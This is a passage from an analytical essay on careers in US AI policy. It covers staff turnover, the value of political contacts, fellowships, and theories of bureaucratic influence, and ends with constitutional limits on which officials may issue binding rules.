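Kathryn Dunn Tenpas, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, has tracked about 65 of the most influential posts in the Executive Office of the President, excluding the cabinet. During Donald Trump's first term, 92 per cent of them changed hands at least once. Under the five presidents before him, the figure for the first four years ranged from 63 to 78 per cent. Tenpas counts promotions as turnover along with resignations, so the figures include aides whose careers advanced. At these rates, an official whom someone is relying on for promotion will probably leave their post before the term ends.

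80,000 Hours says most people in White House policy jobs arrive after years in Congress, agencies or think tanks, and that many leave for senior agency jobs or come back later in higher political posts. It also reports that 41 per cent of mid-level and senior staff under Biden had Ivy League degrees, against 21 per cent in Trump's first term, so how much a credential counts may depend on the administration.

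### Contacts after the patron has gone

The best evidence on how long political contacts keep their value comes from lobbying. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used lobbying firms' mandatory half-yearly reports from 1998 to 2008 to study former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. It measured how each lobbyist's revenue changed after a former boss left Congress, and compared this with the revenue of lobbyists whose former bosses, from the same party and chamber, had stayed. Measuring changes within each lobbyist's own revenue removes lasting differences in ability. Departures affected 233 lobbyists, 88 of whom had worked for a senator.

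Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, who call such connections "a perishable asset", found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when the senator left, or about $182,000 a year for the typical former staff member. The drop was immediate and followed no earlier decline, so it is unlikely that the lobbyist and the senator were just losing influence at the same time. Three years later, revenue was still down by about 20 per cent. The loss was larger if the senator had sat on the Finance committee (36 per cent) or the Appropriations committee (31 per cent). For former House staff, the average effect was small and could have been due to chance, but those whose old boss had sat on the tax-writing Ways and Means committee lost 35 per cent. Lobbyists whose bosses had sat on none of the leading tax and spending committees had no measurable loss.

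The lobbyists still kept about three-quarters of their revenue after their senator left. The other things they had gained in Congress, such as other contacts and knowledge of how bills move, kept their value without the senator. The study measures what clients pay, which is quite different from what a White House personnel office looks for. A political appointment depends more on someone vouching for the candidate, so losing a patron may hurt a would-be appointee more than it hurts a lobbyist. But a senator who leaves to run a department can bring staff along, and the departure then advances their careers.

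Members of Congress leave often enough that relying on one of them is a career risk for staff. Only 44 per cent of the current House and almost two-thirds of the Senate have served since the start of Trump's first term in 2017, according to an NPR count published by KSMU (2025). Someone who joined a representative's office that year was more likely than not to see the representative leave within a decade. Working for several members, or for a committee, reduces that risk. A survey by Roll Call's *Dashboard* (2008) found that 35 per cent of House chiefs of staff had come from another lawmaker's office, which suggests that members valued experience gained with their colleagues.

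### What fellowship alumni can show

Horizon and TechCongress list past fellows and where the programmes placed them. Readers can use these lists to check whether a programme gets people into offices that handle AI, and whether any of them stayed after the fellowship funding ended. The lists do not show how much the fellowship helped, because selective programmes pick people who already have good degrees, technical experience and strong references, many of whom would have found policy jobs anyway.

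A better test would compare fellows with applicants who reached the final round and narrowly missed out. If 70 per cent of the fellows and 60 per cent of the near misses were in government three years later (invented figures), the fellowship would deserve credit for only ten percentage points. It would also help to know the level of the jobs, since an alumnus "working in AI policy" might be drafting export rules at the Commerce Department or writing a newsletter.

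### Twelve people who held leading AI posts

Another approach is to start with people in senior posts and trace their earlier jobs. The table covers twelve prominent holders of US government posts that deal with AI since 2021. It leaves out many deputies and career officials who rarely appear in the press. The years show when each person took the post.

| Person | Post | Earlier career | Earlier executive branch post? |
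|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Estevez | Head of BIS, 2022 | Defense Department official from 1981, rising to a senior acquisition post; consultancy | Yes |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director of OSTP, 2022 | Congressional fellow in 1984; Pentagon research manager; head of the national standards institute; venture capital; head of the Pentagon's research agency | Yes |
| Ben Buchanan | White House AI adviser, 2023 | Academic; joined the White House science office in 2021, then the National Security Council | Yes |
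| Elizabeth Kelly | Head of the AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Obama White House; financial technology; Biden White House | Yes |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of OSTP, 2025 | Investment; technology posts in the first Trump administration; Scale AI | Yes |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Head of BIS, 2025 | Trade lawyer; assistant secretary of commerce; law firm | Yes |
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto adviser, 2025 | PayPal; software founder; venture capital | No |
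| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser, 2025 | Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter; venture capital | No |
| Dean Ball | OSTP adviser, 2025 | Think tanks; newsletter on AI policy | No |
| Collin Burns | Head of CAISI, 2026 | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | No |
| Chris Fall | Head of CAISI, 2026 | Naval research; OSTP; Energy Department; the research nonprofit MITRE | Yes |
| Jay Clayton | Co-leader of the AI task force, 2026 | Corporate lawyer; head of the securities regulator; federal prosecutor in Manhattan | Yes |

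Eight of the twelve had previously held a post in the executive branch. Five came straight from a company, not counting law firms. Of those five, Sacks, Krishnan and Burns had no executive branch experience, while Estevez and Kratsios had worked in government earlier.

At least two began in a junior government post. Estevez spent more than three decades at the Defense Department before running export controls at Commerce. Prabhakar came to Washington as a fellow and was running the standards institute nine years later. Most of the others entered at a much higher level. Clayton's first executive branch post was chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Kratsios started as the country's deputy chief technology officer. Earlier government experience was common among these people, but starting in a junior post was not, and telling newcomers that AI leaders "came up through government"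 confuses the two.

The route also depends on who is president. All four Biden appointees had government experience, compared with four of the eight people in Trump's second administration. Twelve people are too few to prove much, but a newcomer who copies the careers of one administration's appointees may end up applying to another that favors different backgrounds.

The cases of Burns and Fall show how quickly the value of a background can change. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, the Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns once the White House realised this. Fall, who succeeded Burns, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term and had previously worked at OSTP and the Office of Naval Research. In the article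 that gave the 6 per cent figure, 80,000 Hours had recommended a policy job at a top AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, partly because moving into government afterwards would be fairly easy. Burns was a technical researcher, so the case isn't an exact test of that advice, but a job at an AI company now carries a political risk that 80,000 Hours did not account for.

A table of this kind can't show a newcomer's odds, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people with government experience and 1,000 people without it wanted these twelve posts. If eight from the first group and four from the second succeeded, the success rates would be 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 250. Government experience would look like the usual route even though people without it had ten times the chance. Nobody knows the real sizes of the two groups, so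 the eight-to-four split could fit almost any odds.

### Congress or the civil service first

80,000 Hours favours starting with a job in Congress, or a fellowship for those who can get one. It thinks civil service jobs can suit people who already have a strong record outside government or are fairly senior within it, but advises beginners against low-level ones. Its older article suggests first getting a law degree or a relevant master's to enter an agency at a higher grade.

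Others want more young people to go straight into agencies. The Partnership for Public Service has long campaigned for this, mainly because agencies need the staff. That is a good reason for a country to want young civil servants, but it doesn't show whether a particular graduate should start in an agency.

Starting in an agency has advantages for the graduate too. Agency staff usually keep their jobs when their boss leaves, whereas congressional staff may not. In Bolton's data, only 4.4 per cent of GS-13 to GS-15 staff left government in a typical year, so people who reach those grades have time to become the expert on a subject such as chip licensing. 80,000 Hours itself notes that the Senior Executive Service draws mostly on people who rose within government, and calls the Service a useful stepping stone to political appointments. Civil servants also do not have to pick a party, whereas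 congressional staff nearly always do and may be shut out of appointments while the other party holds the White House.

Much of the disagreement comes from judging careers at different stages. 80,000 Hours praises Congress for offering an influential role after two or three years, but warns against the civil service because of the long wait for a senior one. Yet an analyst two years into a job at BIS may also have an influential role, drafting the rule that determines which chips need a licence, while someone three years into a House career is still far from any post with formal authority. The gap between the two careers narrows if both are judged by early influence, and the most important factor is then whether the particular office works on AI. Both are slow routes to senior rank, and most people drop out along the way.

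Congress still has an advantage for someone who is unsure whether policy suits them, because it hires faster and a short stay there looks normal. The civil service is better for someone with technical skills who wants to stay with one subject, but less so now that BIS can dismiss export policy analysts at will. The low departure rates Bolton reports come from a period when civil servants like these were hard to remove.

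### When the important decisions may come soon

The advice changes with forecasts of AI progress, because a career that brings influence in 2045 is of little use to someone who expects the decisive choices before 2030. 80,000 Hours suggests that anyone who expects the most important AI policy decisions within three to five years should move into AI work earlier. It recommends shorter or part-time master's programmes over long degrees, and fellowships or congressional jobs that can quickly place people where policy is made. Even then, it thinks building some career capital is often worthwhile, unless a person is highly confident of very short timelines, such as human-level AI by 2027. It adds that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful.

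The GS-9 analyst from the earlier timetable, starting in January 2027, could reach GS-12 in January 2029 at the earliest. Someone who joins a House office as a correspondent in the same month could be on a third title by the end of 2029, at the average pace of 1.3 years per title. By then both might be drafting AI policy for others to sign.

Most political posts will open at once when a new president takes office on 20 January 2029. By then, the House staff member will have two years' experience and perhaps a boss with friends in the new administration. If the other party wins, the staff member will have no chance of getting one of these posts until at least 2033. The analyst's chances depend less on the result but are also lower, and neither person can do much to improve their chances by working harder.

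80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* says that most entry-level policy roles will not focus on AI but will help readers reach better ones. That makes sense if there is time for a second and third job, but someone who expects the main decisions within two years has time for only one. That job has to be in an office that handles AI, even if the title is modest and the contacts are few. People with ten years' experience in chips, security or law can do better by skipping the junior jobs and entering at the level where their knowledge is already scarce.

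A hypothetical example of how odds and timing interact starts with 1,000 House interns who hope one day to sign binding decisions on AI.

| Stage | Share who get through (invented) | People left | Years since the internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job in Congress | 30 per cent | 300 | Under 1 |
| Legislative work | 50 per cent | 150 | 2 |
| Senior or committee post | 30 per cent | 45 | 5 |
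| Appointed post with power to sign binding decisions | 20 per cent | 9 | 9 |

Nine in 1,000 people get through every stage, after about nine years. Doubling the success rate at any one stage would raise that to 18, so the best stage to work on depends on which rate a person can change, and it isn't necessarily the weakest.

Suppose 1,000 other people apply for a fellowship that accepts one in 20 and starts them in legislative work. Fifty get in. If the later rates are the same, 15 of them reach a senior or committee post and three reach an appointed one. Fellows therefore have a 6 per cent chance of an appointed post, far better than the interns' chance, but the applicants as a group do worse than the interns because most are rejected. Applying takes little effort, so it makes sense to apply and have something else lined up.

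If the important decisions come in year five, the nine people who eventually finish the internship route will not have finished it yet. The 45 in senior and committee posts will be in place, along with some of those who stopped at legislative work, but they will be drafting and advising on decisions that someone else signs.

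## Theories of who really decides in a bureaucracy

Whether drafting and advising count as power depends on how often the person who signs accepts the draft. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have studied this question for a century, and their theories imply quite different prospects of influence for a junior AI official.

### Weber's experts and Neustadt's bargaining president

The German sociologist Max Weber made the classic argument that officials tend to get their way because they know more than the politicians they serve. Sager and Rosser's *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) summarises his model of bureaucracy as a disciplined hierarchy of professionals who win their posts on merit and follow impersonal rules. Weber wrote that specialised office work "usually presupposes thorough and expert training" (translation from Oregon State University's *Bureaucracy*, 2019). A minister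 with a dozen subjects and perhaps three years in the job cannot catch up, and Weber compared such a minister to an amateur facing an expert. Officials are also hard to pressure because, as Weber (1922) describes in *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, regular disciplinary procedures replace a superior's arbitrary power over them, and bureaucracies try to make their posts, promotion and pensions secure.

One objection to Weber's theory is that a minister can get a second opinion. Weber knew this, and wanted the German parliament to have the power to investigate the administration so that officials could not keep their knowledge to themselves. He also thought that businesspeople were the only group outside government who knew more than officials, and only about their own industry. That exception matters a lot for AI, because the companies that build the models know most about them. Weber's theory therefore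 predicts that a junior AI official with real technical knowledge will often sway a superior who lacks it, but will do badly against a company that can brief the same superior.

Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that a president's power is "the power to persuade". Presidents need things from people who have jobs, budgets and supporters of their own, so an order often starts a negotiation. Neustadt studied three cases that looked like pure command: Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and Dwight Eisenhower's dispatch of troops to Little Rock. He concluded that such orders worked without persuasion only when the president was plainly behind them, the wording was clear, the public knew about them, the people receiving them had everything they needed to comply, and nobody doubted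 the president's right to give them. In the steel case, Truman wanted the Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to change wages in the seized mills to push the two sides towards a settlement. Sawyer was slow to act, and the Supreme Court barred any change before he did.

William Howell made the main case against Neustadt in *Power without Persuasion* (2003). He argued that presidents can change policy alone, by executive order, and that the change stands unless Congress or the courts act to undo it. Neustadt's book partly answers this. Presidents can command, but doing so hurts them politically, and they usually do it after less damaging methods have failed. Many executive orders also direct agencies to write a rule or a plan, which leaves the details to other people.

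Under Neustadt's theory, a junior AI official can have some influence over those details. Neustadt thought presidents persuade with the powers of their office, their reputation among insiders and their standing with the public. A junior official has little more than a reputation among a few insiders and any backing from a superior. The theory predicts that such an official will matter when a president's order on AI leaves definitions and deadlines open, and hardly at all when the order meets the five conditions.

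### The Aghion–Tirole model

Weber and Neustadt explain why a subordinate might prevail, but not how often. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) turned Weber's point about knowledge into a model of how often this happens. In the model, a superior has the formal authority to decide, and a subordinate can only propose. In the invented rule on AI testing, the superior would be the secretary who signed after reading four pages, and the subordinate would be the analyst who wrote most of the text.

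The superior and the subordinate can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. All the projects look alike at first, and neither person would pick blindly because each would find at least one of them disastrous. The superior's favourite is worth B to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to the subordinate. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, the superior gets a fraction α of B on average. If the superior's favourite goes ahead, the subordinate gets a fraction β of b. These fractions are above 0 and at most 1, and measure how well the two people's aims match.

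Each person then decides how hard to study the projects. The superior learns everything about them with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate likewise learns everything with probability e or nothing at all. Each further increase in probability takes more effort than the one before.

A superior who has learned the options picks their own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. A superior who has not learned them approves the subordinate's proposal, because the proposal is worth something to the superior and a blind choice could be a disaster. If neither person has learned anything, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore gets their way only by knowing the options when the superior does not, and the probability of that is

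real authority = (1 − E)e.

The subordinate's expected payoff is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of effort.

Aghion and Tirole keep the cost general. To get numbers, let b be 1 and the cost be e²/2. The first term does not depend on e, so the subordinate chooses the e that makes (1 − E)e − e²/2 as large as possible. A little more effort adds benefit at the rate 1 − E and cost at the rate e. The two balance when

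e = 1 − E.

The subordinate's real authority, meaning the probability that they get their way, is then (1 − E)², where E is the probability that the superior knows the options. It falls from 0.81 when E is 10 per cent to 0.16 when E is 60 per cent.

A better-informed superior reduces the subordinate's real authority in two ways. If the subordinate had kept effort at 0.9 when E rose to 0.6, real authority would have been 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. It falls further, to 0.16, because people who expect their boss to overrule them put in less effort.

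The model can also be used to put a value on formal authority. Suppose the superior hands over the right to decide. The subordinate picks their own favourite whenever they know the options, and takes the superior's suggestion when only the superior knows them. With the same cost of effort, the subordinate chooses e = 1 − βE. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and, for simplicity, that the superior knows as much after handing over the decision as before.

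| Chance that the superior knows the options | Chance that a subordinate who can only propose gets their way | Chance that a subordinate with the right to decide gets their way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

Drafting a decision gives an official almost as much power as signing it when the superior neglects the subject, but much less when the superior follows it closely. Someone who expects leaders to keep caring about AI therefore has more reason to want formal authority than someone entering a field that leaders follow less closely.

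### When leaders start to pay attention

In the model, superiors study the options harder when they have more at stake and when they trust the subordinate's aims less. As an invented example, suppose α is 0.5 and studying lowers the superior's payoff by 2E². If the stake B is 1, the choices of the superior and subordinate settle at an E of about 0.14, and the subordinate's real authority is 0.73. If the stake triples, E rises to 0.6 and the subordinate's real authority drops to 0.16.

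The model's main prediction for AI policy is therefore that staff control a subject while leaders neglect it and lose control once leaders care about it. Sean Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* (2001) finds a similar pattern in a different model, where legislators who disagree with officials learn more about the policy themselves and delegate less.

Staff who share the superior's aims keep more of their authority. With the tripled stake, an official with an α of 0.9 has real authority of 0.59, compared with 0.16 for a less trusted official. But the trusted official rarely changes the result. If α is the chance that both people prefer the same project, the trusted official gets a project that an informed superior would not have chosen about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the less trusted one. People who rise because they agree with the boss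 may overestimate their influence.

Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that leave real authority with subordinates even on important subjects. Overloaded superiors cannot study everything, and an urgent decision leaves them little time to check. When there are several superiors, each may leave the checking to the others, although superiors who disagree may check harder and veto more. These conditions are all familiar in Washington, where an AI rule can pass through a department, the budget office and the White House staff in a few weeks.

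Subordinates may also protect their position by keeping quiet. In the model, a subordinate gains from helping the superior learn only if β is greater than e. An analyst with an e of 0.9 whose aims half match the superior's (a β of 0.5) would therefore prefer that the superior stayed uninformed.

The model makes strong assumptions. It treats knowledge as all or nothing, gives the superior a single source of proposals, and assumes the superior gains something from whatever the subordinate likes best. In its basic form, it also assumes that the subordinate does not respond to pay. A real secretary who knows nothing about a proposal can shelve it or ask somebody else. Aghion and Tirole deal with part of this. If one option would harm the superior, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled that option out. Rival advisers are a bigger problem for the model, because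 a lobbyist who explains the options to the secretary raises E with almost no effort on the secretary's part.

A leader's attention may also help staff. A secretary who becomes interested in AI has to learn about it from someone, and may send for the analyst who has worked on it for years. The basic model excludes this because it assumes that an informed superior no longer needs the subordinate. If so, the model should predict more narrowly that control passes from people who draft unnoticed to the few who brief the leader. Most junior officials would still lose control, because senior colleagues usually do the briefing.

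These theories are hard to test. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often superiors overrule staff misses the proposals that staff never made because they expected a refusal. Comparing drafts with final texts, before and after leaders took up a subject, would be better evidence.

### Job protection and the reason to learn

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can learn the options for one decision. But learning export law or how to test AI models takes years, and Gailmard and Patty (2007) asked in *Slackers and Zealots* why anyone would spend those years in government when other employers pay more.

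Their model has a legislature and an official and runs for two periods. Officials are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about pay, and the legislature cannot tell which is which. The legislature decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning how far the official may move policy from the legislature's default. The official decides whether to make the effort to become an expert. Experts can see which policy suits the conditions and adjust it to fit, while other officials have to guess. After the first period, the official can leave for a better-paid job or try to stay, and one who tries to stay keeps the post with probability p.

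Slackers never train, and they leave after the first period. Zealots train only if they expect to use the knowledge for long enough. Suppose that a zealot gives up 15 to train, gains 10 in each period from using the expertise, and gives up 2 in pay by staying for a second period. One period is too short to justify training. Over two periods, the zealot expects to gain 10 + p(10 − 2), where p is the chance of keeping the job, and this is more than 15 only if p is above 0.625. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the chance that an equally expert successor would take over. Job protection raises p, so it can make training worthwhile. The zealot also needs discretion, because an expert without it cannot use the knowledge to improve policy.

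The people who become experts and stay are therefore the ones with strong views. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have either "politicized competence" or no competence, and that the neutral experts civil service reformers hoped for will not appear. New officials also tend to get less discretion than experienced ones, because the legislature does not yet know which of them will become experts.

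The arrangement fails if government jobs are very insecure, if pay outside government is far higher, or if expertise is too hard to acquire. It also fails if officials and legislators want such different things that the legislature withholds discretion. Finally, it fails if nearly every official is a zealot, because each can then rely on the others to acquire expertise.

For AI, the most serious objection is that much of the expertise is portable. A machine-learning engineer can take the same skills to a company for several times the salary, so the prospect of a long government career is not the reason to learn them. Gailmard and Patty accept that their argument covers only knowledge worth more inside the job than outside it, but they show that it still holds if only some of an official's knowledge is of this kind. Knowing how a chip licence moves through BIS would qualify. Cameron, de Figueiredo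 and Lewis (2016) found that the pay and promotion rules that keep committed experts depend heavily on whether companies value their expertise. Rules that work for export analysts could therefore fail for people who test models.

Another objection comes from history. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy*, an expert named Uhler rose to run the Steamboat Inspection Service without any politicians being consulted, at the height of the patronage era, when politicians were filling the Post Office with loyalists. The case shows that systems without job security can still put experts in charge of technical work. But the model explains why staff further down learn, and the case is weaker evidence about them.

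Presidents may also bring in expertise through their own appointees. Lindsey Gailmard (2023) argues that Senate-confirmed appointees and non-career executives have to rely on career officials' expertise, whereas Schedule C appointees may replace it. If so, a career AI analyst could lose influence to a political adviser of the same age.

The theory predicts that a secure junior official with some discretion will learn the subject deeply and gain influence slowly. If Gailmard and Patty are right, the export policy analysts who lost their protection in 2026 should now put less effort into learning the job, or leave sooner, than they otherwise would have. Simply comparing them with the people who test AI models, most of whom are still protected, would not settle whether the prediction holds, because companies also compete harder to hire the testers.

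### Carpenter's agencies with friends outside

The theories so far explain officials' influence by their relationship with the politicians they serve. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) studies officials who built support elsewhere. Carpenter used more than 50,000 pages of documents and data on over 7,000 civil servants to compare three departments in the decades around 1900. The Agriculture Department and the Post Office gained autonomy, which Carpenter defines as politicians deferring to officials even when the politicians would have preferred something else. The Interior Department did not, although it seemed better equipped than any other agency.

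In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Department of Agriculture, won control of the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior, against the wishes of Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House. Two years earlier Cannon had attacked the plan on the House floor, and members who later changed sides had applauded him. Pinchot had meanwhile publicised his bureau's work and brought together women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. The bureau then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not envisaged when it passed the 1905 act. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Department of Agriculture's chemistry bureau, campaigned for 20 years for the food and drug law of 1906, eventually alongside more than 100 organisations.

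The Interior Department had the power to distribute billions of dollars in war pensions and, from 1902, more than $100 million to irrigate the West. It followed Congress's wishes on pensions, wasted the irrigation money and lost control of the forests. Carpenter concludes that autonomy "lies less in fiat than in leverage". Hiring on merit was not enough, because interest groups could still influence who led the agencies. An agency needs a reputation for doing something that nobody else can do, and supporters from more than one party, class or interest. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define reputation as the beliefs that an agency's audiences hold about its abilities, intentions, history and mission.

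Critics who emphasise Congress's power think Carpenter has mistaken delegation for autonomy. Politicians leave an agency alone when it is doing what they want, and from outside that looks the same as giving way to it. On free mail delivery to farms, the centre of the dispute, Carpenter's *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) argues that postal officials led and Congress followed. Congress refused the Postmaster General's requests for $6 million in 1892 and 1893, and petitions for new routes rose sharply only after officials made them a requirement in 1898. But Carpenter also grants that funding levelled off from 1908 because Republicans had all the routes they wanted, which fits the critics' view better. Pinchot's fees are stronger evidence of autonomy, since powerful members of Congress denounced them and still could not stop them. According to the review article *Defining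 Bureaucratic Autonomy*, scholars still need a better theory of how to measure autonomy.

Junior staff play a small part in these stories. The innovators were bureau chiefs, as Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) points out, and Wiley's campaign lasted longer than many careers. Carpenter's theory predicts that a junior AI official will gain more from the office's reputation than from their own. CAISI, which cannot bind anyone, could become more influential than its formal powers suggest if companies, security agencies and campaigners all came to depend on its tests, but it would have to offer something that private evaluators do not. BIS can bind companies, but without a reputation and allies it could end up as weak as Interior did.

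### Kingdon's policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the same proposal can fail for years and then pass in weeks. It draws on 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the federal government. Kingdon described three "streams" that flow mostly independently: problems that come to leaders' notice, proposals that specialists keep refining, and political events such as elections. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes leaders want to act. "Policy entrepreneurs" must then quickly put forward a proposal they have ready, because windows soon close. Presidents and other visible politicians mostly decide which subjects get attention, while career officials, congressional staff and academics have more say over the options.

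Critics usually complain that policy windows can be identified only in hindsight, since anyone can say that a law passed because its window was open. They also doubt that the streams are independent, because officials with a favourite solution look for problems that suit it. Kingdon allowed for such links, and noted that some windows open on a schedule, such as those created by budgets, expiring laws and new administrations. In AI policy, officials can prepare for the annual defence bill and the inauguration on 20 January 2029. They cannot prepare for windows opened by accidents, which the theory explains better than it predicts.

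On this theory, a junior AI official who has a finished draft on the day of a serious incident could see it become policy, even if nobody would read it in the months before. Attention from leaders helps the drafter here, whereas in the Aghion–Tirole model it hurts. Both theories can hold if the effect of attention changes over time. Just after a shock, leaders care about the subject but have not had time to learn it, and Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to check urgent proposals less. After some months, leaders or their advisers know enough to choose for themselves.

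If that is right, leaders should approve staff drafts on AI almost unchanged in the first weeks after a shock and rewrite more of them over time. If leaders rewrote drafts from the first day, that would be evidence against Kingdon's account of where options come from. Continued staff control of a subject years after a president took it up would be evidence against the prediction about attention, unless the leaders were too overloaded to learn the subject or had agreed with their staff all along.

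## What the law lets each office decide

Staff can shape a draft, but it binds nobody until someone with legal authority signs it. In the US federal government, that authority comes from the Constitution or from a statute, which usually names the president, a department head or a commission. Lower-ranking officials can use it if whoever holds it delegates it to them. A career official's chance of making binding decisions on AI therefore depends on how much authority the Constitution allows leaders to delegate and how much they choose to delegate.

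### Officers and employees

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution governs appointments to offices that carry power. The president nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior Officers". The clause does not cover other federal workers, whom the courts call employees.

The Supreme Court distinguished officers from employees in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created a commission to enforce election law, and congressional leaders had chosen four of its six voting members. The Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer. People Congress had picked could not write binding rules or bring enforcement suits, but they could still investigate and gather information, as Congress's own committees do.

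The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018) applied this test to the commission's five in-house judges. Staff had selected them, and the commission could review their decisions. The Court still held that they were officers, because they held permanent posts created by statute and had wide discretion in running trials. One of them had found that Raymond Lucia broke securities law, and the Court's decision gave Lucia a new hearing before someone else. All five judges had career appointments, so a career official can be an officer if the right person makes the appointment.

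*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned how much an inferior officer may decide alone. Patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary sat in panels of three and could cancel patents, and no superior could overturn their decisions. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only an officer nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate could make the final decision in such a case. As a remedy, it let the director of the patent office review the panels' decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Preserves Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2021) explains that the ruling covers one kind of trial-like proceeding, and that the justices who wrote the remedy expressed no view on supervision outside such proceedings. The ruling therefore does not settle who must be able to review an export rule.

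The newest case, and the closest to AI testing, is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025). It concerned a panel of unpaid experts who grade preventive treatments. The panel only gave advice until 2010, when Congress made most insurers cover whatever it graded A or B. The Court held that the members are inferior officers, whom the health secretary may appoint, because the secretary can dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it takes effect. According to Harvard Law Review's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc*, the Court left unclear how those two controls combine.

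CAISI's testers are in roughly the same position as that panel was before 2010. If Congress required new models to pass their tests before release, the testing itself could continue unchanged. But whoever decided which models had passed would probably be exercising significant authority, and would therefore need a proper appointment. A Senate-confirmed superior would probably also need some way to step in.

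An ordinary employee, such as the GS-9 analyst, needs no special appointment to research, draft, test, recommend or apply a rule that leaves little room for judgement. Only an officer, or someone acting on an officer's behalf, can make a binding decision that involves real discretion. Agencies routinely rely on people acting for officers, though lawyers dispute how far the law allows this.

### Career staff who sign binding rules

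Erickson and Berry (2019), in *But Who Rules The Rulemakers?*, checked who had issued each of the 2,952 rules that the health department published from 2001 to 2017. The two, who work for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which sues agencies over regulation, judged 71 per cent of the rules unconstitutional because the person who issued them lacked the right appointment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accounted for 89 per cent of those, and career employees had issued 98 per cent of its final rules. Twenty-five of the FDA rules each had an economic impact of more than $100 million. At the department's Medicare agency, people other than Senate-confirmed officers issued only a quarter of the rules.

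Erickson and Berry's count of signatures is more reliable than their argument that only Senate-confirmed officers may issue rules. That argument goes further than anything the Supreme Court has held, and their employer was also suing over one of the rules, a 2016 regulation that put e-cigarettes under tobacco law. Leslie Kux, who had worked at the FDA for 30 years, signed it. In April 2019 the FDA's commissioner ratified the rule while denying that anything was wrong with it. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2020 because of that ratification, without deciding whether Kux could have issued it alone.

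A signature is also weak evidence of who made the decision. Kux had the formal authority to issue the rule, but before Kux signed it, White House reviewers had removed the draft's most disputed part, the restrictions on flavoured e-cigarettes.

Gelblum (2024) makes the main legal objection in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices*, arguing that someone who uses a sitting officer's power on that officer's behalf is a deputy, and that American law has treated deputies as non-officers since the first Congress. Every case in which the Supreme Court has applied the "significant authority" test involved duties that a statute gave to the post itself. A superior can take back delegated power at any time, even from an employee who is hard to fire, so the chain of command stays intact. The argument has strong historical support, but the Court has not ruled on it.

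Gelblum accepts that the delegation fails if the superior's office is empty, since there is nobody to act for. When the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* appeared in June 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency, which helps to run the new tests of AI models, had not had a Senate-confirmed leader at any point in the president's second term. Staff who used that leader's powers by delegation would have a weak legal basis for doing so unless an acting head could lawfully fill the post.

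Delegation extends well beyond health. For *Submerged Independent Agencies*, Feinstein and Nou (2022) searched the Federal Register from 1979 to 2019 for rules in which officials delegated powers. They labelled 1,400 delegations by hand and used most of them to train a program to separate real powers, such as imposing penalties, from routine tasks, such as authenticating documents. That left 3,358 delegations of real power. Political appointees made 99 per cent of them, and 59 per cent went to civil servants. At the highway safety agency, for example, a career associate administrator can issue standards to prevent car theft, while the administrator keeps the final say on safety and fuel economy.

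These figures show that delegation is common, but *Subdelegating Authority in the Executive Branch* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) cautions that the number of delegations may not reflect their importance. The search also missed any unpublished delegations.

Feinstein and Nou found in *Strategic Subdelegation* that appointees hand over more power when civil servants' politics are close to their own. Appointees seldom take that power back, partly because they may not know it was delegated. Feinstein and Nou quote a former securities commissioner who warned new colleagues that they might learn of a "Commission action" from a newspaper.

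Leaders can quickly take back power they have delegated when a subject becomes politically important. In 2019 Mark Sandy, a career official at the White House budget office, signed the first formal hold on military aid to Ukraine and questioned whether it was legal. Within days, a political appointee took over his authority to release the money. In September 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, used a single memo to take back the power to sign new rules, which the FDA and other agencies had held. Both cases fit the Aghion–Tirole prediction that subordinates lose control once leaders start to care about a decision.

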